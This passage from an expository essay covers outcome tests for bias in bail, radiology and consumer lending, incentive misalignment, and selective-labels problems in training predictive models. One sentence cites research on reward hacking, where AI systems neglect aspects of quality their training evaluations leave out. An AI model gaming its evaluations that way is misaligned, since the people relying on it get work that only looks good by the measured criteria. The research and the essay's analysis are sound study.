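Economists disagree about what a gap in misconduct rates between marginal defendants of different races proves. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defines racial bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination. A judge meets that standard if the judge ranks defendants as a correct prediction of misconduct would, given some set of information that may include race, and applies the same threshold to everyone. Hull proves that marginal defendants of different races then have equal misconduct rates, so a gap rules out accurate prediction with a single threshold.

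Random assignment does not reveal whether a judge's values or beliefs are responsible for a racial disparity in the judge's decisions. Suppose two judges predict risk by averaging the typical risk in the defendant's racial group with an impression from the hearing. The typical risk among Black defendants is 30%. One judge knows this but deliberately jails Black defendants above a predicted risk of 15% and white defendants above 20%. The other uses 20% for everybody but wrongly believes that the typical risk among Black defendants is 40%. This error adds 5 points to each prediction for a Black defendant, so the two judges make the same decisions. Hull gives a general version of this example, and Arnold and colleagues likewise show that their models of prejudice and mistaken prediction lead to the same test.

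More evidence can sometimes rule out prejudice as the only cause. Hull shows that if a judge predicts risk accurately and merely sets a different threshold for each race, the marginal failure rate within each race must rise as the judge releases more people. If that rate falls, the judge must be ranking some people wrongly or by something other than misconduct.

That "something other" is an omitted payoff, something the judge cares about but the analyst's outcome leaves out. Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy are more sceptical of outcome tests than Hull, partly for this reason. According to Hull, they define bias relative to the judge's particular information and find that the test needs an "extended Roy model". In such a model, only the predicted outcome and characteristics that the analyst also observes can affect the decision.

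Suppose a judge accepts a higher risk from anyone who cares for young children, whatever their race, and the file doesn't mention children. If more of the marginal white defendants are parents, marginal white defendants will fail more often than marginal Black defendants. The judge has treated Black and white parents alike, so there is no bias under a definition that compares people who look identical to the judge. Hull's definition counts this as bias because the judge departed from a mandate to consider only misconduct. Hull presents his definition as one useful interpretation of the test, not the one every study must have intended. The disagreement is therefore largely about what to call bias, and both sides would accept that an unequal result can come from a payoff the analyst has missed.

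Blame can be such a payoff. In the model that Arnold and colleagues use, the benefit of releasing someone includes what the judge personally gains or loses from a reputation for being lenient or tough. Suppose a judge sets D at 3 and C at 10 for everyone, but newspapers give more coverage to crimes by released Black defendants. If B is 5 for Black defendants and 2 for white defendants, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.25. The outcome test would correctly detect unequal treatment, even though the judge views harm and liberty the same way for both groups.

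Arnold and colleagues checked for omitted payoffs using other outcomes, such as missed court dates and particular types of crime, and found similar results. They also note that white defendants at the margin were no more likely than Black ones to be employed afterwards, so a wish to protect jobs probably does not explain the gap. These checks make some explanations less likely, but none measures fear of publicity, and all concern only *differences* between races. If judges expect the same blame whatever the defendant's race, it can push all their thresholds far below what they would otherwise choose without causing an outcome test to fail.

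Passing the outcome test would not show that a court treats people fairly, either, because the test is not designed to detect statistical discrimination, which can violate American anti-discrimination law. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used random assignment to estimate average misconduct risk by race in New York City. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to discrimination, some of it statistical.

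### When decision-makers differ in skill

The examples so far mostly assume that judges agree about who is risky and differ only in how much risk they accept. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested this assumption on radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. They divided a diagnosis into two steps. The radiologist first estimates how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, which takes skill, and then chooses the probability above which to treat, which depends on preferences.

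Differences in skill can look like differences in preference. Suppose 15 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists both want to treat anyone whose chance of having it is above 13%. One reads the X-rays perfectly and treats only the 15 who have pneumonia. The other learns nothing from the X-rays, gives every patient a 15% chance, and treats all 100. An analyst who assumed equal skill would conclude that the second radiologist was far more afraid of missing a case.

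Differences in skill also break monotonicity, because radiologists who read the same images with different accuracy will rank patients differently. Under monotonicity, a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia more often would diagnose it in every patient that a colleague who diagnoses it less often would, plus some others. The first radiologist should therefore miss no more cases than the second, and usually fewer.

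Chan and colleagues checked this with 5.5 million X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Hospitals assigned the images to radiologists nearly at random, depending on when patients arrived and who was available. The study counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and came back with one within 10 days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

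Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If one radiologist diagnoses 90 patients in 1,000 and misses 5, and another diagnoses 120 and misses 10, the instrumental-variable ratio is (10 − 5)/(120 − 90), or about +17%. Read literally as a causal effect, this would mean that diagnosing a patient and prescribing antibiotics makes the patient more likely to return with pneumonia. Chan and colleagues call this kind of conclusion nonsensical and reject the monotonicity assumption for their data.

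The two rates can be used to rank some radiologists by skill. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients and misses more cases than a colleague must be less skilled. A radiologist who diagnoses 5 fewer patients per 1,000 but misses 12 more cases must also be less skilled, because the 5 fewer diagnoses could account for at most 5 of the extra misses. This ranking requires random assignment, but it doesn't assume that radiologists have the same preferences. It leaves many pairs unranked, for example when one radiologist diagnoses 10 more patients and misses 4 fewer cases than the other.

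To estimate skill and preferences for every radiologist, Chan and colleagues added a structural model, a set of equations describing how a radiologist turns information into a choice. The model assumes that each radiologist receives a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is above a cut-off. Each radiologist uses the cut-off that best serves their preferences, given how accurate their signal is. The model attributes differences in accuracy to skill. After accounting for accuracy, it attributes the remaining differences in cut-offs to preferences.

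| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of signal with patient's condition | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cost of a miss relative to an unnecessary diagnosis | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |

Considering a miss 6.71 times as bad as unnecessary treatment implies a decision threshold of 1/(1 + 6.71), or a 13% chance of pneumonia. The 10th and 90th percentiles of this ratio imply thresholds of about 15% and 11%, so the radiologists' preferences are fairly similar. Since they all consider misses much worse than unnecessary treatment, the less accurate ones diagnose more people to avoid misses. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

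If radiologists differed only in preferences, a rule making them all diagnose at the same rate would improve matters. In the estimated model, such a rule can do harm, because a less accurate radiologist who has to diagnose fewer patients will miss more pneumonia. Training radiologists to read X-rays more accurately would help more. An AI system trained on the pooled files could similarly learn to copy the less skilled radiologists' extra diagnoses. Those diagnoses are a sensible response to poor information, and a system that reads X-rays more accurately would not need to make them.

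Separating skill from preference still doesn't isolate intended preferences, whether the radiologist's or the hospital's. Worry about blame for a missed case would raise the 6.71 estimate just as concern for the patient would. Incentives might affect measured skill too. More skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that effort contributes to accuracy. If a hospital rewarded speed, some of the resulting errors would show up in the model as low skill.

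How far this applies to bail is uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite research in which lenient judges' extra releases led to about as much additional crime as releasing the same number of defendants at random would have, which suggests that judges rank defendants poorly. But Arnold and colleagues compared defendants with similar records and found no sign that lenient judges were better or worse than strict ones at predicting risk.

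### More than two options

Treating bail as a choice between release and detention leaves out money bail and supervision. In Philadelphia and Miami, the median money bail was $6,000, and only 57% of defendants met the monetary conditions for release. Whether a defendant is recorded as released therefore depends partly on what they could afford. If a judge sets money bail intending the defendant to pay it and go home, an analyst who codes the result as detention will overestimate how strict the judge meant to be.

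Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that judges who overestimated Black defendants' ability to pay would appear biased in their test. To examine this, they compared money bail with release on non-monetary conditions. Avoiding money bail raised the chance of release by nearly the same amount for marginal defendants of both races, and the estimated bias was similar when they studied the choice between these conditions instead of release itself.

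Extra options can also violate the exclusion restriction. Return to the strict and lenient judges, and suppose that the lenient judge also removes the electronic monitors from 200 people whom the strict judge would release with monitors. Let x be the failure rate of the 100 extra people released, and y the increase in failure caused by removing a monitor. The 20 extra failures then satisfy

100x + 200y = 20.

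If monitors make no difference, x is 20%. If removing a monitor raises the risk of failure by 5 points, those 200 people account for 10 of the extra failures, and x is 10%. The usual ratio is 20% either way, so in the second case it would put the threshold at twice its true level.

One leniency score cannot determine both x and y. The analyst needs judges whose habits differ in more than one way, such as a third judge who releases the same 100 extra people without removing any monitors. If that judge has 70 failures, x is 10% and y is 5 points. Courts may not have enough such judges, and the calculation also requires judges to rank defendants in the same order for each option. Arnold and colleagues cite evidence that, in the cities they studied, the amount of bail and the non-monetary conditions had no separate effect on defendants' outcomes. Their result also held when they controlled for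 the amount of money bail.

### Checking the design in practice

*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019) jointly tests exclusion and monotonicity. If both hold, two judges with the same release rate release the same kinds of people, so their failure rates should match except for chance. A graph of failures against release rates should therefore follow a single curve. The curve's slope must also be possible, since 10 extra releases on bail cannot cause 15 extra failures. Failing the test shows that an assumption has failed, but not which one, and passing it doesn't prove that both are true.

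When strict monotonicity fails, Frandsen and colleagues suggest *average monotonicity*. Roughly, for each defendant, the judges who would release that person must be more lenient on average than the judges who would not, though individual judges can be exceptions. The instrumental-variable ratio is then still a properly weighted average of the effects of release. That is good enough for studying whether detention prevents crime. It is less useful for finding a threshold, because the average can include people whom some judges consider very safe and others consider very dangerous, and who may not be close to any judge's threshold.

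A defendant's own case can affect the leniency score even after the analyst leaves it out of the judge's average. This happens because analysts usually adjust decisions for the court and shift before they calculate the score. In a shift with 10 cases, each decision makes up a tenth of the shift's average. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which also leaves the case out of the adjustment. UJIVE avoids the resulting bias even with many judges or control variables. They also use it to check random assignment and average monotonicity, and to examine whether the results are likely to apply to people outside the marginal group. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) gives similar practical guidance, with a worked study of pretrial detention.

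The design covers only the cases on which the judges would disagree, and better estimators do not change that. In the two-judge example, both judges would release 600 defendants and both would jail 300. Comparing the judges shows how the other 100 behave if released, but not how many of the 300 would have failed, yet an AI system would have to decide all 1,000 cases. Hull describes finding a single judge's threshold more directly by inducing that judge to release more or fewer people from a randomly chosen set. This avoids assuming that different judges rank defendants alike, although the threshold would still reflect any concern the judge has about blame.

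### Shared and unequal incentives

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the court has enough cases to estimate both judges' thresholds exactly, at 0.19 for the strict judge and 0.21 for the lenient one. With D fixed at 3, at least three accounts of the judges' values fit these thresholds.

| Account | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Thresholds without blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | C = 16, B = 0 | C = 14, B = 0 | 0.19 and 0.21 |
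| Equal blame | C = 11, B = 5 | C = 9, B = 5 | 0.27 and 0.33 |
| Unequal blame | C = 10, B = 6 | C = 10, B = 4 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

When both judges face the same blame, the differences between them come entirely from their values. The blame lowers both thresholds, but this effect can't be detected because the court has no judge free of blame to compare them with. Such shared incentives are likely to be common, since judges in one court often face the same newspapers and voters, and examiners in one office usually work under the same pay scheme.

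With unequal blame, the two judges have identical values and differ in leniency only because of their incentives. An analyst who took leniency as a measure of values would conclude that the strict judge cares more about crime. Training only on the most lenient judge's files would not remove the effect of blame, since it would give a threshold of 0.21, whereas both judges would choose 0.30 without blame. If there were no blame at all, training on those files would favour one judge's values over the other's.

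An analyst needs information about the incentives to tell these accounts apart. Knowing that one judge is about to retire and another faces an election would help, for example, though the analyst would still have to assume that the two have similar values. Pay schemes are easier to observe than blame. When an institution pays its examiners according to one outcome but wants another, as a UK consumer lender did, an analyst can run the outcome test on each outcome and compare the results.

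## Comparing the outcome decision-makers are paid on with the outcome the institution wants

A British company that made small, expensive loans gave its loan examiners a bonus that shrank when borrowers defaulted early. The company earned most of its money from customers who kept borrowing for a year or two. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) used the company's files to test whether the bonus affected who got a loan. The files were unusually useful because they showed, for each borrower, both whether they defaulted early, which counted against the examiner, and the long-run profit that the company wanted.

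### Why institutions reward the wrong outcome

Economists call this a multitasking problem, after a theory in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a bonus for test scores gives a teacher a reason to spend more time drilling pupils in basic skills and less time encouraging curiosity, which mostly doesn't raise scores.

Suppose a teacher will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are split between drilling and curiosity. The value to the school is the product of the hours spent on each. With a fixed wage, the school can ask for an even split and get 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for test scores might get 50 hours out of the teacher, but they would all go on drilling, and the value would be 50 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if an unmeasured task is essential and the worker finds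 an hour of either task equally tiring, the best contract has no bonus.

In less extreme cases, the best bonus rate for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school values a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces, and it is derived from the teacher's personal cost of effort. If an hour of drilling displaces half an hour spent encouraging curiosity, and the school values time on curiosity twice as much as time on drilling, the expression is zero and the school should pay no bonus.

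Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, found that the efficiency of a contract depends on how the performance measure relates to the employer's objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI systems whose training evaluations cover only some aspects of quality. They prove that, under their assumptions, such systems put too little effort into the aspects left out.

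The British examiners had only one task, approving or refusing each applicant. Their bonus could still distort their decisions by making some kinds of applicant more attractive than others.

### Who got the bonus, and for what

The company's first loans averaged £290 over 5.5 months, at an annual rate of 663%. About 35% of them ended in default. After a month, a borrower in good standing could top the loan back up to its original amount, and these top-ups produced most of the profit. Repayment of the original loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

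Examiners received a fixed salary and a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that went into default within the first few months. Nothing in their pay depended on long-run profit. As Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) explained in an earlier working paper with the same title, the company thought it was not feasible to wait one or two years to measure an examiner's performance. Many examiners would have left by then, since turnover was 62% over six months.

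### The approval rule

The model starts from the link between the two outcomes. For an applicant in group g,

short-run result = β_g × long-run profit + noise.

β_g is the amount by which the short-run result improves with each extra pound of long-run profit. It is low for a group whose members often miss early payments but remain valuable customers, perhaps because their income is volatile. The examiner receives a bonus of b for each unit of short-run result, so the expected bonus from approving someone is b × β_g × E[long-run profit], where E[ ] means the examiner's expectation. The examiner approves when

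b × β_g × E[long-run profit] ≥ t.

Here t is the cost of making the loan as the examiner sees it. It includes the company's cost of tying up the money and, as for the bail judges, any concern for reputation. Dividing both sides by b × β_g gives the decision threshold in long-run profit:

E[long-run profit] ≥ t/(b × β_g).

The lower β_g is, the more profitable an applicant has to be. The examiners in the model are not prejudiced, because t is the same for every group, and they hold no false stereotypes, because they predict both outcomes accurately.

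Suppose the short-run result is also in pounds, the bonus is 10p for each pound of it, and t is £10.

| | Steady incomes | Volatile incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run result per £1 of long-run profit (β_g) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Long-run profit needed for approval | £200 | £400 |
| Short-run result at that threshold | £100 | £100 |

An applicant who would bring in £300 gets a loan if she is in the steady group, where the examiner's expected bonus is £15, but not if she is in the volatile group, where it is only £7.50. The lender could correct this by paying 20p instead of 10p for the volatile group, but Dobbie and colleagues assume that anti-discrimination law forbids this. Doubling the bonus for everyone would halve both thresholds, but the volatile group's would still be twice as high as the steady group's.

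The last two rows of the table show what an analyst can recover. At the margin, the long-run profit is t/(b × β_g) and the short-run result is t/b. Dividing the short-run result by the long-run profit gives β_g, which measures how poorly the bonus reflects a group's value to the lender. The analyst needs the contract to separate t from b, and even then t combines the company's costs with the examiner's concern for reputation.

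### The gap in long-run profit

The company assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation within each branch. Applicants who were foreign-born and did not speak English saw examiners of the same background, so Dobbie and colleagues compared examiners within the same branch, month and nationality. Their data cover 45,507 applications and 254 examiners from May 2012 to December 2014. The most lenient examiner's applicants were 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan than the strictest examiner's. The exclusion restriction is more believable here than in many court settings, because examiners met each applicant once, could not legally give advice, and had no say over the amount, interest rate or repayment schedule.

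Dobbie and colleagues then ran the outcome test on long-run profit, using examiner leniency as the instrument. Marginal native-born applicants yielded £197, and marginal immigrants yielded £570 more. Marginal older applicants yielded £347 more than marginal younger ones. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about £230 to £910 for the immigrant gap and £28 to £668 for the age gap, so the evidence on age is much weaker. Profits from marginal men and women did not differ significantly. Comparing average profits instead of profits on marginal applicants would have given gaps of only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older applicants, and wrongly suggested bias against women.

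Profit data can also reveal a distortion that affects every group equally, which the outcome test on bail decisions could not do. Nobody knows what failure rate a bail judge should accept at the margin, but a lender that wants profit should keep approving people until the next one barely covers the cost of serving them. Across all groups, the marginal applicant yielded £334, more than the £267 from the average borrower. These figures leave out the direct costs of lending, but unless serving a customer cost nearly £200, the examiners were too strict by the company's own standard even with native-born applicants.

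### Incentives, prejudice or false stereotypes

As with the bail judges, prejudice or mistaken beliefs could also have produced the gap at the margin. Dobbie and colleagues list three predictions that separate these explanations from their own.

| Evidence | If the bonus is the cause | If prejudice or false stereotypes are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early default among marginal applicants | Same in each group | Generally lower in the disfavoured group |
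| How examiners rank applicants | By early default | By long-run profit |
| Early default at a given long-run profit | Higher in the disfavoured group | No prediction |

*Early default at the margin.* Marginal immigrants were 2.5 percentage points less likely than marginal native-born applicants to default on their first loan, and marginal older applicants were 14.4 points less likely than marginal younger ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to support Dobbie and colleagues' conclusion that examiners were unbiased when judged by the outcome that affected their pay. The 95% interval for immigrants runs from about 25 points less default to 20 points more. For older applicants it runs from 35 points less to 6 points more, and the estimate is in the direction we would expect if examiners were prejudiced against them.

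Even an exact match in early default would not rule out prejudice. In the table of steady and volatile incomes, an examiner who cares only about long-run profit might demand £200 from the steady group but £400 from the volatile group out of dislike. The short-run results at the margin would again be £100 for both groups. An exact match would be a coincidence, but with estimates this imprecise, a rough match would be enough to hide the prejudice.

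The best evidence for the incentive explanation comes from the applicants whom stricter examiners turned away. Dobbie and colleagues trained one machine-learning model to predict long-run profit and another to predict early default. They started with the borrowers whom the most lenient fifth of examiners had approved and used each model to choose more people to reject. They then compared the results with those under stricter examiners, who had seen similar applicants. The approval rate of the next most lenient fifth was 8.5 percentage points lower.

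| Who chooses the extra 8.5 points of rejections | Change in profit per applicant | Change in default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter examiners | −£29 | −2.3 points |
| Machine-learning model, all characteristics | +£38 | −4.8 points |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | +£33 | −3.9 points |
| Credit score | +£9 | −0.5 points |

The stricter examiners' extra rejections lost the company money and were less profitable than random rejections would have been. The rejections did reduce defaults much more than rejections based on the credit score or chance would have, so the examiners clearly had some skill at the task their bonus rewarded. Dobbie and colleagues call the examiners nearly as good as the algorithm at reducing defaults, which seems generous for this comparison, since they achieved about half of its reduction. The contrast between the two columns is still hard to explain if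 examiners were trying to maximise long-run profit.

The bonus can create a gap between groups only if their short-run results understate their value by different amounts. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of early default, predicted profits were £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. They did not differ significantly between men and women, the only comparison with no gap in marginal profit. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that immigrants and older people had less cash to fall back on. Both groups had lower credit scores at a given income, but the files did not include borrowers' income and spending over time, so this explanation is a guess.

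The pattern fits the model, but the amounts are small. If examiners treated everyone with the same default risk alike, differences of £38 and £24 would account for only about 7% of the gaps of £570 and £347 at the margin. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the smaller ones average over all applicants and predicted profits usually vary less than actual profits. Marginal immigrants may also be unusually profitable. But the confidence interval for the immigrant gap starts at £230, about six times £38, so something besides the bonus may have contributed.

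Dobbie and colleagues also looked for direct signs of the other explanations. Many immigrants saw an examiner from their own background, and the examiners tended to be older, which makes simple hostility less likely. The results also don't fit the common theory that stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups, because the real differences favoured the groups that examiners turned away. Immigrants were 2.1 times as likely as native-born applicants to be in the top quarter for predicted profit, and older applicants were 2.6 times as likely as younger ones. Experience did not reduce the examiners' bias, although it did reduce bias among the bail judges in Miami. Longer-serving examiners were slightly better than newer ones at avoiding defaults and relatively worse at finding profitable customers.

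We would expect that last result if examiners were learning to earn their bonus, but also if they were learning from the only results they see. An examiner who leaves within six months has little chance to watch a customer top up a loan for two years, and might honestly believe that the company makes money by avoiding defaults. The files don't show whether examiners held this false belief or acted out of self-interest. To tell the two apart, it would help to change the bonus without changing the examiners' information, as experiments on loan officers' pay have done.

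In either case, a system that imitated these examiners, or inferred a reward from their decisions, would learn to avoid early defaults and to reject profitable immigrant applicants.

### What a rule based on profit would earn

An alternative is to train a system on long-run profit instead of the examiners' decisions. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that such a rule would earn the company £163 (61%) more per applicant at the margin and £55 (21%) more per applicant overall. At each level of predicted profit, actual profits were similar across nationalities, ages and genders, so there was no sign that the rule itself was biased against any of these groups.

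Nobody knows what profit rejected applicants would have yielded, so for these estimates Dobbie and colleagues used the model's own predictions. They made the strong assumption that the predictions were perfect and that examiners had noticed nothing relevant that was missing from the files. They then used the same predicted profits to compare the people the model would choose with the people examiners chose. Judging a model by its own forecasts tends to overstate its gains. In the working paper, the gains were 58% at the margin and 30% overall, so the overall figure fell by nearly a third between versions. The £38 figure from the comparison with stricter examiners is more trustworthy because it uses the actual results of people who received loans.

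### Using the comparison elsewhere

The same approach could work wherever an institution rewards one outcome and wants another. An analyst runs the outcome test on both outcomes, checks which one decision-makers seem to use to rank cases, and sees whether the two outcomes diverge more for some groups than for others. If a gap between groups appears in the desired outcome but not in the rewarded one, this suggests that the incentive produced the gap.

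Both outcomes must be recorded for the same cases, and this is often the hardest condition to meet. The lender knew what each customer eventually paid. A court can record whether a judge's decision led to a bad headline, but it has no agreed measure of whether justice was done. The usual requirements of an examiner design also apply. Even with 45,507 applications, the estimates for early default were very imprecise.

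The analyst must also know the incentive, ideally in detail. Dobbie and colleagues could not publish the exact bonus contract because it was confidential, and the company made several small changes to the period over which defaults counted. They found similar results with different periods, including default in the first month alone, but outsiders cannot check the explanation against the contract. Suppose the contract paid an examiner v for each loan and deducted f for each early default. An examiner who cared only about the bonus would lend until the chance of default reached v/f. Marginal applicants defaulted 44.7% of the time, so f should be roughly 2.2 times v. If the real deduction were ten times the payment per loan, some other motive would have to explain why examiners lent so freely.

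Finally, the analyst has to assume what the institution's aim is, and a small change in that aim can reverse the conclusion. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) studied a US online lender whose software approves and prices loans automatically. If a lender cares only about average profit and prices risk accurately, each group's loans should earn about the same. Across 79,251 loans, those to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned 8.3% to 8.8%. Coots and colleagues interpreted the lower return as favourable treatment of Black borrowers.

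However, the lender was not aiming for equal returns, because it sought higher returns on riskier loans. Coots and colleagues could test whether this explained the gap because the lender had disclosed its target return for each loan. The targets for Black borrowers were among the highest, which makes their low actual return look more like a mistake. The researchers' reconstruction of the lender's risk model also underestimated Black borrowers' risk. If the targets for Black borrowers had been the lowest, the lender could have intended the 7.7% return. Coots and colleagues add that regulators may not want to rely on a lender's account of its own targets.

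### When the institution's measure is also a poor stand-in

The British company wanted long-run profit, but profit is not an obvious measure of what lending is for. Most of the profit came from people topping up loans at several hundred percent interest. Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of such credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown, and that they could not estimate whether the bias hurt anyone. If the loans left many borrowers worse off, an examiner who refused people likely to default was protecting some of them, and the bonus brought decisions closer to the public's interest. The bias would then be an incentive artifact if judged by the lender's values, but not necessarily if judged by the borrowers'.

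The comparison can also miss a serious bias if the institution's measure misrepresents its aim. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues) examined software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. It looked fair on costs, since at the median risk score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

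The cause has the same form as β_g in the lending model. Costs rise with illness, but they understate it more for Black patients, whose care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust or poor treatment by doctors. If a hospital rewarded its staff for predicting costs and also said its aim was low costs, the rewarded and desired outcomes would agree, so comparing them would reveal no problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured target is harder to detect than other kinds.

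Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had a third set of outcomes, including diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory tests. They ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" also compares new models trained on different targets. When the model predicted costs, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black, and the group accounted for 16.5% of all spending. When it predicted active chronic conditions, 26.7% of the group were Black, and the group accounted for 12.1% of spending. A health system that mainly wants to save money has some reason to prefer the cost model, and one that wants to reach the sickest patients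 should prefer the other. Its past enrolment decisions would not show which model to choose, because doctors had mostly followed the existing algorithm's scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with the same score.

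## Correcting for outcomes that were never observed

The British lender could not see what profit its rejected applicants would have brought, and bail records have the same gap because a defendant in jail has no chance to skip court. This is called the selective labels problem, in which an outcome can be observed only if the decision allowed it to occur. A developer who distrusts judges' decisions because blame may have influenced them might prefer to train a system on what defendants later did. But the system can learn only from the conduct of defendants the judges released, so the judges' incentives can affect the training data even when the system doesn't imitate the judges' decisions.

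### How the gap misleads a model

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, state the problem formally. Let X be the recorded facts about a defendant and U the facts that only the judge saw. D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if the defendant would fail when released, by missing court or committing a crime, and 0 if not. The record then contains

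Y = Y* if D = 1, and a blank if D = 0.

The developer wants P(Y* = 1 | X), the chance that a person with these recorded facts would fail. Training on released defendants gives P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) instead, no matter how many cases the court supplies. The two are equal if release is unrelated to Y* among people with the same X, a condition statisticians call missing at random. This condition doesn't hold when a judge uses U to predict failure.

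Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give the example of gang tattoos that judges can see but the case file doesn't record. Suppose that 20 of 100 young defendants have such a tattoo and would fail 60% of the time if released, while the other 80 would fail 10% of the time. The judge jails everyone with a tattoo. The record shows 80 releases and 8 failures, so a model learns that young defendants have a 10% risk. If a court releases all 100 based on this estimate, 20 of them will fail. Testing the model on held-back cases wouldn't reveal the error, because the only ones with outcomes also involve defendants without tattoos.

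Selective labels can also make a model rank people in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors need an invasive test, catheterisation, to confirm a blocked coronary artery, so only the patients they choose to test get a definite diagnosis. Some heart disease shows on an ECG, but some, including many cases of unstable angina, may not.

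Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients with normal ECGs and 1,000 with abnormal ones. In each group, 100 patients have disease that an ECG can't show. Another 300 in the abnormal group have disease that an ECG can show. Doctors test 90% of the abnormal group, regardless of any other information they have. In the normal group, they test 90% of the 100 patients with disease, whose symptoms or blood tests look alarming, and 5% of the other 900.

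| | Tested | Diseased, among tested | Untested | Diseased, among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 135 | 90 (67%) | 865 | 10 (1%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients predicts higher risk for those with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. That is correct for the tested patients, but a hospital that used the model to find missed cases among untested patients would check the wrong people first.

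Schubert and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. They trained three ECG models on catheterised emergency patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it, where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients, but only 0.38 to 0.48 when predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days among untested patients.

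The choice of target made a large difference. Schubert and colleagues trained models to predict particular diagnoses in a separate group of patients in Chongqing, China, then applied them to the untested American patients. Models of heart attack types that tend to show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71, while a model of unstable angina scored 0.31. The mechanism in the table may not explain the whole reversal, because cardiac events have causes other than missed diagnoses and doctors may avoid catheterising the frailest patients.

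### Contraction

In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a way to compare a model with human judges without guessing any missing outcomes. Nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but everyone knows that a released defendant, if jailed, could not have failed. The method therefore only ever moves people from release to jail:

1. Find a lenient judge and a stricter one who received similar defendants, ideally through random assignment.
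2. Rank the defendants whom the lenient judge released by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the release rate matches the stricter judge's.
4. Count the failures among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's failures.

Suppose the lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those released fail. The stricter judge releases 800 of another 1,000, and 75 fail. To match the stricter judge's 800 releases, the analyst drops the 100 defendants with the highest predicted risk from those the lenient judge released. The files show that 30 of those 100 failed.

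| | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Lenient judge, minus the model's 100 riskiest | 800 | 60 |
| Lenient judge, minus 100 at random | 800 | about 80 |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 75 |

At the same release rate, the model's choices lead to 15 fewer failures than the stricter judge's. The stricter judge did only slightly better than chance.

The model may estimate some risks wrongly because it trained only on released defendants. Such errors would lower its score under contraction, which evaluates the model on what defendants did, not on its forecasts. Contraction also doesn't require monotonicity, the assumption that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would.

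However, the 60 failures result from combining a lenient judge's decisions with a model's. The 100 people the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout. On its own, the model might release 40 of them and jail 140 of the others. Contraction can't evaluate that policy because nobody knows what the 40 would have done if released. It also can't evaluate any release rate above the lenient judge's 90%.

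### Bail in New York City

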